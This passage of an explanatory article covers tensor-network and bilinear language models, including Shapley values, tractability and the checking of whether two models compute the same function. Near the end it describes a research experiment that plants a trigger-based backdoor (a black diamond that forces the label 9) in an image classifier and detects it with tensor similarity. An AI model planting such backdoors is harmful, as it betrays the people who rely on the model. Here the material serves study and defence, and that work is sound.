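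Tabular foundation models may have more in common with kernel machines than their architecture suggests. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Biloš and colleagues, who found that different tabular foundation models all make their final prediction by a simple comparison of the new row with the labelled ones. If so, much of their advantage lies in how they represent a row before comparing it. A transformer produces that representation, so the simple last step doesn't make the whole model analyzable.

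On TabArena's regression tasks, a user who needs guarantees and chooses xRFM over the best available method can expect about 10% more error on average. The gap is roughly the same for boosted trees, which banks and hospitals already use widely, and much larger for tensor networks on photographs or text.

### Images and language

On images, accuracy depends heavily on the kernel. The support vector machine in the earlier comparison reached only 56.7% on CIFAR-10. In 2023 Ben Adlam and colleagues at Google reached 91.2% with a kernel derived from an infinitely wide convolutional network, which compares images patch by patch as convolutional networks do. They described this as the best result for a pure kernel method. It comes close to the 92–95% in the earlier table of neural networks, but it required a lot of computation. The team added altered copies to expand the 50,000 training images to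 a million, and spread the calculation over many graphics processors. Each comparison between two images was also computationally demanding, because kernels of this kind relate the pixels of one image to those of the other.

xRFM has no built-in knowledge of images and treats each pixel as a column in a table. It still classified Fashion-MNIST with an error of 8.8%, or about 91% accuracy, slightly better than the matrix product models but behind the best neural networks. For ImageNet, researchers have usually applied kernel machines to features that a neural network had already extracted, so the accuracy says little about what a kernel could learn from the pixels alone.

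Kernel machines were once a standard tool for sorting documents by topic, but nobody appears to have trained a competitive general-purpose language model as one. One obstacle is scale. A trillion training tokens would give a similarity table with $10^{24}$ entries, and even a solver with a limited number of centres would have to choose them from a trillion passages. Another is the kernel, because two sentences can share nearly all their words and mean opposite things, and a recursive feature machine can only stretch or shrink directions in its input. A transformer's activations give it more useful directions than raw text does, and kernel machines trained on activations have given strong results as monitors.

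## Can a transformer be built as a tensor network without losing much performance?

A transformer can probably be built as a tensor network without losing much performance, at least at the sizes tried so far. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately. Both contain nonlinear functions that a tensor network can't represent, but multiplication can replace almost all of them. In the largest published test, on models of about 500 million parameters, a transformer rebuilt in this way (a tensor transformer) needed about 4% more training data to match a standard one. Commercial language models are tens to hundreds of times larger. The tensor structure has also proved hard to use in models with more than a few layers.

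### The bilinear layer

An ordinary feed-forward layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix, applies a nonlinearity such as ReLU, and multiplies by a second matrix. A bilinear layer instead multiplies $x$ by two matrices, $L$ and $R$, and then multiplies the two results element by element (written $\odot$). A third matrix, $D$, produces the output:

$$y=D\,(Lx\odot Rx)$$

Each output is therefore a weighted sum of products of two inputs:

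$$y_k=\sum_{i,j}B_{kij}\,x_ix_j,\qquad B_{kij}=\sum_h D_{kh}L_{hi}R_{hj}$$

The numbers $B_{kij}$ form a third-order tensor, with one index for the output and two for the pair of inputs. For each output $k$, these numbers form an interaction matrix that shows how strongly each pair of inputs affects that output. Appending a constant 1 to $x$ lets the layer include linear and constant terms, since $x_i\cdot1=x_i$ and $1\cdot1=1$.

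Storing $L$, $R$ and $D$ is enough to represent the whole tensor. With vectors of 512 numbers and 2,048 hidden units, they have about 3.1 million entries in total, while the full tensor has about 134 million.

In 2020 Noam Shazeer compared several feed-forward layers in a language model and found that the bilinear layer beat the ReLU layer and came close to SwiGLU, which passes $Lx$ through a smooth nonlinearity before the multiplication. Many open models now use SwiGLU, so removing that nonlinearity would make their feed-forward layers bilinear.

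Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared bilinear and SwiGLU versions of a six-layer model with about 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories. The SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's final loss (the average of $-\ln p$ per token, in nats) in 6% fewer passes through the data. But the bilinear model ran faster, and with equal training time the losses were almost the same, 1.337 and 1.336.

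The team also converted an existing model, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. SwiGLU's nonlinearity becomes linear when one of its parameters is zero, and the team gradually lowered that parameter during further training. After 400 million tokens, about 0.01% as many as in TinyLlama's original training, the loss was about 0.05 higher than for a copy that kept the nonlinearity, which means perplexity was about 5% higher. The gap was still closing. This suggests that converting an existing model could take much less training than starting from scratch. However, the result was not a tensor network, because the conversion left TinyLlama's attention layers unchanged.

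### A worked example

Take a bilinear layer with two inputs and one hidden unit that computes $y=(x_1+x_2)(x_1-x_2)$. Here $L=(1,\ 1)$ and $R=(1,\ -1)$, and multiplying each entry of $L$ by each entry of $R$ gives the interaction matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The −1 at the top right and the 1 at the bottom left both multiply $x_1x_2$, so they cancel. Averaging each entry with its mirror image across the diagonal, which is called symmetrising, removes this redundancy without changing the function:

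$$\frac12\left[\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix}\right]=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The layer computes $x_1^2-x_2^2$. Its features are the eigenvectors of the symmetrised matrix, (1,0) and (0,1), with eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the first input raises the output and the second lowers it. A layer with two hidden units, one squaring $x_1$ and the other squaring $x_2$, could have quite different weights but the same symmetrised matrix. Comparing the matrices would prove that the two layers are equivalent.

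Every symmetrised interaction matrix can be broken down like this. If its eigenvectors are $v_i$ and its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, the output is

$$y=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2$$

No term mixes two eigenvectors, so one can study each separately. The breakdown is less obvious for $y=x_1x_2$, which acts as an AND gate when the inputs are 0 or 1. The eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and the eigenvectors point along (1,1) and (1,−1):

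$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$$

If only one input is on, the two terms cancel. If both are on, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. A pair of eigenvalues with opposite signs and similar sizes therefore suggests that a layer may be detecting whether two inputs are on together.

### Bilinear attention

An attention head computes a score $q_i\cdot k_j$ for each pair of tokens, where the query $q_i$ and the key $k_j$ are linear functions of the two tokens' vectors. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. The head then outputs the weighted sum of the values $v_j$, which are also linear functions of the tokens' vectors.

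Exponentials and division are not polynomial operations. Bilinear attention replaces them with the product of two scores, each from its own set of queries and keys:

$$o_i=\sum_j (q_i\cdot k_j)\,(q'_i\cdot k'_j)\,v_j$$

Each term multiplies five linear functions of the input, so the output is a polynomial of degree 5. The weights can be negative and don't have to sum to 1. Softmax remains only at the end of the model, where it turns the final scores into probabilities for the next token.

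Bilinear attention is somewhat less selective than softmax attention. Suppose two tokens have scores of 10 and 9. Softmax gives the first about 2.7 times the weight of the second, and if every score doubles, the ratio rises to about 7.4. If both sets of queries and keys in bilinear attention give these scores, the ratio is 1.23, and doubling the scores doesn't change it. A bilinear head can single out one token only by giving the others scores much closer to zero.

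Bilinear attention can be faster than softmax attention on long texts. The product of its two query-key scores equals a single inner product between two longer vectors. One contains every product of an entry of $q_i$ with an entry of $q'_i$, and the other contains the corresponding products for the keys. This is the kernel trick in reverse, and it lets the model keep a running total over the keys and values seen so far instead of comparing every pair of tokens. If each query has $d$ entries, the work grows as $d^3$ times the length of the text, compared with $d$ times the length squared for softmax. The running total therefore takes less computation once the text is longer than $d^2$ tokens, or about 16,000 for a typical $d$ of 128.

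The same $d^2$ also limits what the head can express, because its matrix of attention weights has a rank of at most $d^2$, while a softmax matrix can have a rank as high as the number of tokens. With $d=128$, the limit has no effect on texts shorter than 16,000 tokens. On longer texts, the head has to compress everything it has read into a total of fixed size, much as a matrix product state does, although that total holds about 2 million numbers per head.

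### The largest training test

In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained four language models of about 500 million parameters, one for each combination of feed-forward layer (SwiGLU or bilinear) and attention (softmax or bilinear). The training data was FineWeb, a large collection of web text. He compared how much training each model needed to reach a loss of 3.0, a perplexity of about 20.

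Changing the feed-forward layers made almost no difference. Bilinear attention slightly hurt performance, and the fully bilinear model needed about 4% more batches of data. Given the experiment's weaknesses, Riggs estimated that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax. This range is his personal judgement, not a statistical interval.

Several details make the 4% uncertain:

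- Bilinear attention has twice as many query and key matrices, which gave those models about 10% more parameters. Extra parameters usually help, so a comparison at equal size might look worse. Riggs tried to control for this with differential attention, a published design that also computes two attention patterns. It did 100% worse than expected in his runs, possibly because of a bug, so it was little use as a control.
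- The figure counts batches, not hours. Softmax attention actually ran much faster, because it used highly optimised GPU code that doesn't yet exist for the bilinear version. Riggs assumed that with equal effort the two would take the same time per step.
- In earlier runs at about the size of GPT-2 small, the smallest of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 models, the tensor variants did much worse. This might suggest that they improve faster with size, but Riggs thought it more likely that the training code was closely tuned to softmax models of that size.
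- The models normalise their queries and keys, which means dividing each by its own length. This is not a tensor operation, so a small part of the model falls outside the tensor network. The models also normalise each token's vector between layers. Riggs considers that step compatible with a tensor network, though strictly speaking it also involves division.

With only one model for each combination, chance could also explain part of a 4% difference. Even so, a 15% penalty would be far below the tenfold increase in training that supporters think a hospital or bank could afford.

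### Larger models

No larger training run or scaling law for tensor transformers appears to have been published. Riggs left scaling laws for later because he thought it more urgent to find out whether anyone could interpret these models. He also said he would not expect companies to use them for their most capable systems if they scaled much worse, say by 50%.

The closest evidence comes from linear attention methods, which also drop softmax, so that computation grows in proportion to input length. *On The Application of Linear Attention in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) reports training image transformers of three sizes on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images. Training loss fell with model size along a similar power law for linear and softmax attention. This makes it more plausible that larger models can do without softmax, but these were not tensor transformers, and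 results from three sizes of image model are weak evidence about language models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) describes "mounting evidence" that polynomial models can perform comparably to the best architectures. Several independent results support this for bilinear feed-forward layers. For complete tensor transformers, the paper relies mainly on Riggs's experiment, and Riggs is a co-author. A replication by another group, with equal parameter counts and several runs of each model, would strengthen the evidence considerably.

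### What researchers can read from the weights

The bilinear layer is attractive because its eigenvectors can show, without any data, what it has learned. Pearce and colleagues trained small image classifiers, each with one bilinear layer, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For each class they computed the interaction matrix and its eigenvectors from the weights alone.

Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were far from zero, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. Many of these eigenvectors matched recognizable visual features. For the digit 5, the first two with positive eigenvalues matched the horizontal stroke at the top, in different positions, and the next two matched the bottom curve. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues matched strokes that a 5 shouldn't have. For trousers, the top eigenvector matched the gap between the legs. Models of the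 same size trained from different random starting points had similar top eigenvectors, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

The eigenvectors also showed that classifiers trained without added noise relied partly on pixels at the edge of the image, where digits almost never appear. Using only the weights, the team designed patterns that, when added to images, made the classifier mistake other digits for a chosen one. One pattern changed only edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images.

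Pearce and colleagues tested their method on a puzzle with a known answer, which Stephen Casper set in 2023. Solvers had to work out the rule a network had learned for labeling images, which was whether they resembled a secret picture of a 1 or its negative. Earlier solvers needed the training data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task, and its one large eigenvector showed the secret picture. Their method would not have worked on Casper's original network, which was not bilinear.

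Language models were harder, because the inputs and outputs of a middle layer have no obvious meaning. The team first used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that break activations into many features, few of which are active at once. They then examined how a bilinear layer in their TinyStories model combines these features. One output feature raises the probability of positive words such as "good". It activates when the text contains a negation such as "not" and other features are raising the probability of negative words such as "bad". Its two largest eigenvalues were 0.62 and −0.66, the same pattern as the AND gate above.

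Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this example. They also checked many features in models of up to 335 million parameters, and for most of them, an approximation using two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 with the true activation. A correlation of 0.75 means the approximation accounts for a little over half of the variance, which is useful for forming a hypothesis but much too loose for a proof. The result also depends on the autoencoder. Training one 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's other scores hardly changed. Autoencoders learn from data, so this part of the analysis is no longer based on the weights alone.

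### Joining the layers together

An analysis of one layer can miss structure that spans several. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis et al., 2025) shows how to treat a whole stack of bilinear layers as a single tree of tensors. As in Nie's image networks, each layer doubles the polynomial's degree, so $n$ layers give degree $2^n$. The last layer's tensor is the root of the tree, and two copies of the previous layer's tensor feed into it. Each of those takes two copies of the layer before it, and so on down to $2^n$ copies of the input.

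The team's algorithm uses this tree to find which dimensions matter to the model as a whole:

1. Working up from the input, rewrite each layer's tensor so that it preserves lengths, and push the remainder into the next layer. This produces the tree version of a matrix product state's canonical form.
2. Working back down, compute for each bond a matrix that measures how much every direction contributes to the complete tensor. Its eigenvectors rank the directions by importance.
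3. Drop the least important directions.

They tried this on a three-layer network that classifies photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) with about 85% accuracy. The algorithm could remove around 70% of the dimensions without reducing accuracy. Analysing each layer separately had not revealed that so many were unnecessary. By one measure of effective size, the four bonds had between 83 and 229 dimensions in that analysis, and between 2 and 13 when the team analysed the whole tree. The first two layers were almost entirely linear, so the team could trace the last layer's features back to the pixels, where they looked like digits.

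These bilinear networks were slightly less accurate than ReLU networks, although Dooms and colleagues call their accuracy equal. With one to four layers, the bilinear networks scored between 83.8% and 86.5%, and ReLU networks scored 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points higher at each depth. The bilinear networks avoided the problem of normalisation by dividing by a single average over many inputs during training. After training, this average was a fixed number that the team could absorb into the weights.

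### The objection from depth

The degree grows even faster in a tensor transformer. Attention multiplies it by 5 and the feed-forward layer by 2, so each pair of layers multiplies it by 10, and 18 pairs would give a degree of up to $10^{18}$. Even a polynomial of degree 10 in 512 variables has about $4\times10^{20}$ possible terms, so calling a tensor transformer analyzable may seem pointless.

The usual reply is that nobody needs to write the polynomial out. All the copies of a layer in the tree are identical, so a model with 20 bilinear layers has about a million leaves but only 20 different tensors. Some calculations can use this repetition. For example, one can find the size of the complete tensor in 20 steps instead of a million by computing a small matrix of inner products for the first layer, using it to compute the matrix for the second, and so on. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use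 the same approach to measure how similar two tensor models are.

This reply works for calculations that can proceed layer by layer, but one limit is that different trees can represent the same function. For example, one network might compute $x_1x_2$ in its first layer and square it in its second, while another computes $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ and then multiplies them. Both compute $x_1^2x_2^2$, but their complete tensors have no nonzero entries in the same positions, even after symmetrising each layer, so a direct comparison would give a similarity of zero. A correct comparison has to symmetrise over all the copies of the input at once while keeping the tree shape that makes the calculation fast.

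Approximation also gets harder with depth. Dooms and colleagues prove a bound on how much their truncation changes the complete tensor, but it divides the allowed error among all the bonds in the tree. That makes 15 shares with three layers and about 2 million with 20, so almost nothing could be dropped from a 20-layer model while keeping the guarantee. They also do not establish how an error in the tensor affects the model's loss. The algorithm's memory use grows with the cube of the layer's width, and one layer of width 4,096 would need about 275 GB.

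The reply also doesn't help anyone who wants to read the polynomial. Riggs acknowledges that a term-by-term analysis would fail because the number of terms grows too quickly. Finding the model's largest possible output also remains hard. The largest language model that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested their measure on had two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, which makes it a polynomial of degree 25. Supporters concede that they can't yet interpret a tensor transformer even as large as GPT-2 small, so the 500-million-parameter models show that the architecture trains well but not that it can be interpreted at that size.

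### Approximating an ordinary network

Researchers who don't want to train a new model can try to approximate an existing one with polynomials. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derive formulas for the polynomial that best fits an ordinary feed-forward network with one hidden layer, assuming that the inputs follow a normal distribution. For a single ReLU whose input has mean 0 and variance 1, the best quadratic is

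$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\approx0.2+0.5z+0.2z^2$$

This approximation accounts for about 97% of the variance in the ReLU's output, but at $z=-5$ it gives about 2.7 instead of 0. Inputs that extreme are very rare under the normal distribution, so they hardly affect the average error, but an attacker could choose one deliberately.

Quadratic approximations of a network trained to classify MNIST digits explained over 95% of the variance in its output. A simpler linear approximation identified ten directions in the 784-dimensional input space that the network depended on. Removing four of them from every image lowered the network's accuracy below 50%, and removing all ten lowered it to chance, although people could still read the digits.

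The method is hard to extend because each additional degree multiplies the number of coefficients by the number of inputs. Belrose and Rigg consider degree 2 the practical limit for networks with tens of thousands of inputs. Even for MNIST, the exact quadratic formula was too demanding for realistic inputs, so they started from a simpler case and adjusted the coefficients by training on samples.

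Another option is to leave the network unchanged and re-express its activations. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) trains autoencoders whose features are quadratic polynomials of a network's activations. These features can capture curved arrangements as well as straight directions, and in one case the first digits of years formed a circle. One can calculate exactly how similar two of these autoencoders are, or how their features combine, but such results describe the autoencoders and not the network that produced the activations.

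*TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) represents an entire ordinary transformer as one tensor that is exact for the input being studied. The method runs the transformer on that input and replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result. For instance, a ReLU that received 3 becomes multiplication by 1, and one that received −2 becomes multiplication by 0. Attention weights and normalisation factors are fixed at the values they took on that input. All the steps are then linear, and combining them gives a tensor with an entry for every pair of an input number and an output number. For a text of 128 tokens with 768 numbers each, that is about 9.7 billion entries. The experiments covered models with up to a billion parameters.

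The tensor is useful for attribution. Masking the tokens or image patches that it ranked as most important changed the internal states of image models and of BERT, a language model from 2018, more than masking those ranked highest by earlier ways of combining attention weights. Results for models that generate text were less clear. But each input freezes the nonlinear steps at different values and produces a different tensor, so the method can't answer questions about many inputs at once.

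Atad and colleagues prove a bound on the error when one tensor is applied to a nearby input. The bound is the size of the tensor times the size of the change in the input, plus the amount by which the transformer's true output changes. It can't provide a robustness certificate because the second term is the unknown quantity that a certificate would have to bound.

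## What can be computed exactly about a tensor network model?

Besides averages, one can calculate exactly how much each input to a matrix product state contributed to an output. One can also check whether two such models compute the same function, and rewrite a model's parameters so that they reveal nothing about the training data beyond what its outputs reveal. Some of these results extend to other tensor networks. All of them have been proven, but the quantities one can calculate are never quite what a doctor or a security auditor would want to know.

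### Shapley values

For the toy function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+2x_1x_2$ at (1,1), switching off each input in turn gave effects that added up to more than the output. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, and researchers now apply it to the inputs of a model. The method switches on the inputs one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in output. An input's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

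Suppose that an input counts as 0 until it arrives. If $x_1$ comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and $x_2$ then raises it to 3. If $x_2$ comes first, nothing happens until $x_1$ raises the output from 0 to 3. On average $x_1$ gets 2 and $x_2$ gets 1, and the total is now right. For $n$ inputs the formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)\big]$$

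Here $V(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ are present, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in $S$ come before input $i$.

Shapley values depend on how "absent" is defined. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) follows a common rule in which absent inputs take random values from a stated distribution and $V(S)$ is the average output. If both toy inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, $V$ is 1 with neither present, 2 with only $x_1$, 1.5 with only $x_2$, and 3 with both. The Shapley values are then 1.25 and 0.75, which add up to the difference between the output and its average. These values differ from the earlier pair because "absent" is defined differently, though both pairs are exact. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) treats the baseline and the rule for absent inputs as modelling decisions.

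### Writing the calculation as one contraction

For a model with 100 inputs, the formula has $2^{99}$ terms per input, and each term needs averages of its own. Marzouk and colleagues avoid listing the terms by building a tensor network that adds them all up:

1. *Weights.* One tensor holds the fraction for every subset $S$. The fraction depends only on the size of $S$, so a chain can produce it by carrying a running count of the inputs present. The chain also has to remember which input $i$ the calculation is about, so a bond dimension of $n^2$ is enough.
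2. *Values.* Each input gets a small "router" tensor, which reads whether that input belongs to $S$. If so, the router passes the input's actual value to the model. If not, it passes a value from the distribution.
3. *Contraction.* Joining the routers to the weights, the model and the distribution, and summing over all the shared indices, gives the Shapley values.

If the model and the distribution are both matrix product states, their tensors combine position by position into a single chain. Its bond dimension is $n^2$ times the model's bond dimension times the distribution's. With $n = 30$ inputs and bond dimensions of 10 and 5, this is 45,000. That is large, but many of the entries are zero, and processing one input at a time requires only the count, which reduces the bond dimension to 1,500. The total work is polynomial in $n$.

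Parallel processors can shorten the calculation further by multiplying neighbouring matrices in pairs, so 1,000 matrices become 500, then 250, and only one remains after ten rounds. Marzouk and colleagues prove that the time grows only as a power of $\log n$ (polylogarithmic time) if the number of processors can grow polynomially.

There is a shorter route when absent inputs simply count as 0. Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2025), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, set all the other inputs to a common fraction $t$ of their actual values and measure what switching one input on does. For the toy function at (1,1):

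$$f(1,t)-f(0,t)=1+2t,\qquad f(t,1)-f(t,0)=2t$$

Averaging over $t$ from 0 to 1 gives 2 and 1, the same Shapley values as before. With $n$ inputs, the difference is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $n-1$, so $n$ values of $t$ determine it. For 50 inputs, each Shapley value takes 100 evaluations of the model instead of about $10^{15}$. Like the shortcut for averages, this method relies on the function being linear in each input separately.

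Heidari and colleagues also apply it to other models, by fitting a tensor network to the model's behaviour around the case being explained. The Shapley values are then exact for the substitute. If the substitute's $V(S)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the original's for every subset, its Shapley values are within $2\varepsilon$ of the original's. With many inputs there are too many subsets to check, so in practice $\varepsilon$ is estimated, and the bound depends on that estimate. On molecules small enough for a full calculation, Heidari and Rabusseau matched the exact values with a cosine similarity above 0.99, using as few as 50 evaluations of the original model.

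### Which models allow exact Shapley values

Computing exact Shapley values for tensor networks of arbitrary shape is #P-hard, as is contracting them. Marzouk and colleagues show that decision trees, tree ensembles, linear models and linear recurrent networks can all be converted efficiently into matrix product states, so the fast parallel method works for them too. Being able to compute exact Shapley values is therefore no reason to prefer a matrix product state to boosted trees, which already had exact algorithms. The new method's main advantages are speed and a wider choice of distributions for the absent inputs, including hidden Markov models and Born machines.

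Computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard for general neural networks, and earlier work found it intractable even for a single sigmoid neuron with binary inputs. To find what makes the problem hard, Marzouk and colleagues studied binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1. Limiting the depth doesn't make the problem tractable, because one hidden layer is enough to encode a logical formula. Each hidden neuron checks one clause, and the output neuron checks that every clause holds. Exact Shapley values for this network could then be used to count the formula's solutions.

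Limiting the network's width reduces the work. A binarized neuron switches on when at least $R$ of its inputs agree with its weights, so a chain that processes the inputs in order can reproduce the neuron by counting agreements up to $R$. A layer of $W$ neurons needs $W$ such counts at once, which makes about $R^W$ combinations. The work grows as $R^W$ times a polynomial in the depth and the number of inputs. With $R=10$, a width of 5 gives 100,000 combinations and a width of 50 gives $10^{50}$. Most networks in use have layers of hundreds or thousands of neurons, so this result is more useful for designing small analyzable networks than for explaining existing ones.

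### What an exact Shapley value leaves out

The parity model shows how little an exact Shapley value can convey. For a 100-bit string with even parity, the output is 1. If absent bits are 0 or 1 with equal probability, the average output is ½ whenever at least one bit is missing. When the bits are added one at a time, only the last one changes the average, from ½ to 1. Each bit is last in one order out of 100, so its Shapley value is 0.005, even though flipping any single bit changes the output from 1 to 0.

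The reason is that a Shapley value merges an input's own effect with its share of every interaction. Heidari and colleagues write it as

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{\mu(S)}{|S|}$$

where $\mu(S)$ is the part of the output that appears only when all the inputs in $S$ are present together. In the toy function, $x_1$ contributes 1 alone and the pair contributes 2 jointly, so $x_1$ gets $1+\tfrac22=2$ and $x_2$ gets $\tfrac22=1$. The function $2x_1+x_2$ has no interaction at all, but at (1,1) it has the same output and the same Shapley values. Someone who wants to know what happens without $x_2$ needs to tell the two apart, because the output falls by 2 in one case and by 1 in the other.

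One can also compute interactions between pairs of inputs exactly, with about $4n$ evaluations per pair. Thirty inputs have 435 pairs, which is manageable, but they have over a billion subsets. A full list of interactions has one entry per subset, so it is as long as the table of cases that the Shapley value was meant to summarise.

Another objection is that the random values can describe patients who can't exist. If a model uses age and weight, the usual rule will at some point combine a four-year-old's age with an adult's weight, and the average will include the model's output for that combination. Marzouk and colleagues acknowledge the published criticisms of Shapley-based explanations and say they don't aim to defend the method's axioms.

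In *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models*, Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues (2026) used a matrix product state version of a model that predicts whether a cancer patient will respond to immunotherapy. They fixed the cancer type and calculated exactly how the prediction changed with each other feature, averaged over the rest. For pancreatic cancer, hardly any feature mattered. None of the pancreatic patients in the training data had responded, so the model gave all of them low probabilities whatever their test results. A doctor treating pancreatic cancer would want to know this, and explanations of one patient at a time could easily miss it.

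### Checking whether two models are the same

For two matrix product states $f$ and $g$ with discrete inputs, one can add up the squared difference over every possible input:

$$\sum_x\big(f(x)-g(x)\big)^2=\sum_x f(x)^2-2\sum_x f(x)\,g(x)+\sum_x g(x)^2$$

Each sum on the right is a ladder of two chains, like the constant $Z$ of a Born machine, and takes little computation to contract. The total is zero exactly when the models agree on every input. For the two parameter settings of the three-bit parity model, each sum is 4, so the total is $4-8+4=0$.

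The proof assumes exact arithmetic. Suppose $g$ accepts the same 100-bit strings as the parity model, except for one secretly chosen string that it rejects. A bond dimension of 3 is enough to build $g$. The cosine similarity between the two models, which is the middle sum divided by the square root of the product of the other two, is about $1-8\times10^{-31}$. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits and would round this to 1. Exact integer arithmetic would detect the difference here, but the parameters of trained models already contain rounding errors.

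### Tensor similarity

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues developed a comparable measure, tensor similarity, for models that take real-valued inputs and are built from bilinear layers. The first step is to symmetrise the interaction matrices, so that layers computing the same function have the same matrices.

The next step replaces the sum over discrete inputs with an average over random ones. If every input independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the similarity is

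$$\text{sim}(f,g)=\frac{\mathbb E[f(x)\,g(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E[f(x)^2]\;\mathbb E[g(x)^2]}}$$

Nobody has to draw any samples, because these averages follow from the weights. For quadratic functions with symmetrised matrices $A$ and $B$,

$$\mathbb E[f(x)\,g(x)]=2\,\mathrm{tr}(AB)+\mathrm{tr}(A)\,\mathrm{tr}(B)$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Take $f=x_1^2-x_2^2$ and $g=x_1^2$. The formula gives 2 for the average of $fg$, 4 for $f^2$ and 3 for $g^2$, so the similarity is $2/\sqrt{12}\approx0.58$. The score always lies between −1 and 1, and it is 1 only if one function is a positive multiple of the other.

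For deeper models, the algorithm works layer by layer with a small matrix $G$ of inner products between the two models' internal dimensions. It starts with the identity matrix and updates $G$ once per layer:

$$G_{\text{new}}=D_f\Big[(L_fGL_g^{\top})\odot(R_fGR_g^{\top})+(L_fGR_g^{\top})\odot(R_fGL_g^{\top})\Big]D_g^{\top}$$

The two terms in the bracket correspond to the two ways of matching $L$ and $R$ between the models, and together they account for the symmetrisation. The trace of the last $G$ is the inner product.

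This recursion includes $2\,\mathrm{tr}(AB)$ but omits $\mathrm{tr}(A)\,\mathrm{tr}(B)$. In the example it gives 0.71 instead of 0.58, so scores between 0 and 1 depend on the version used, though a score of 1 means the same thing in both. With several layers, the recursion also symmetrises each layer separately. A score of 1 still proves that the functions are equal up to scale, but a lower score no longer proves that they differ, since two networks can compute the same function, such as $x_1^2x_2^2$, in different ways.

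### The backdoor experiment

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues planted one in a classifier for SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. After training the classifier normally, they trained it further with a small black diamond added to the upper right corner of 10% of the training images and those images labelled 9. The attack then worked on 96% of images with the diamond, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%.

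The team saved versions of the model before and after the attack and compared them in pairs. The separation score is the average similarity between versions from the same side of the attack, minus the average similarity between versions from opposite sides. A higher score means the attack shows up more clearly.

| What was compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
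| Tensor similarity, all classes | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

The last row requires knowing the trigger, which a defender normally wouldn't know. Among the measures that don't require this, tensor similarity separated the versions best, even though it uses no data. Looking at one class at a time also pointed to the digit the attacker had chosen.

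For now, tensor similarity is better suited to the narrower job of checking an update that is supposed to leave most of a model alone than to detecting backdoors. The backdoor test relied on versions from before the attack, which a hospital that downloads a finished model wouldn't have. The measure also responds to harmless changes. In another experiment, the team taught a classifier the digit 9, made it forget the digit and taught it again, and the similarity for class 9 fell and recovered each time. An auditor would learn that something about the 9s had changed, but not whether it was an attack or what the trigger looked like. The paper gives no threshold or false alarm rate.

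The reference may not have to come from the same training run. The team also trained a separate classifier and took the difference between its versions before and after it learned the digit 9. When they compared the original classifier with this difference, they saw the same pattern of forgetting and relearning. Nobody seems to have tried this with a backdoor.

A high similarity score also doesn't rule out large disagreements on rare inputs, because the score is an average. Consider two one-layer models with 784 inputs and one output, both with a typical output of about 1 on Gaussian noise. A similarity of 0.99 means that their outputs typically differ by about 0.14. But if the whole difference lies along one direction, their outputs differ by about 64 on an input of typical length that points in that direction. Gaussian noise would almost never produce such an input, but an attacker would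 choose it.

Real images don't look like Gaussian noise. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained toy models on nine kinds of input and compared tensor similarity with the similarity of the models' outputs. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight of them. It was 0.61 for the ninth, in which one of the model's four inputs was always −10, because many weights then had no effect on the output but still counted towards tensor similarity.

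The largest model in the study, a two-layer attention-only transformer, had just 2.9 million parameters. Tensor similarity divided its training into distinct phases, while other measures separated only the earliest versions of the model from the rest. The team did not plant a backdoor in this model, so there is no evidence yet on whether the method can find one in a language model.

### Removing traces of the training data

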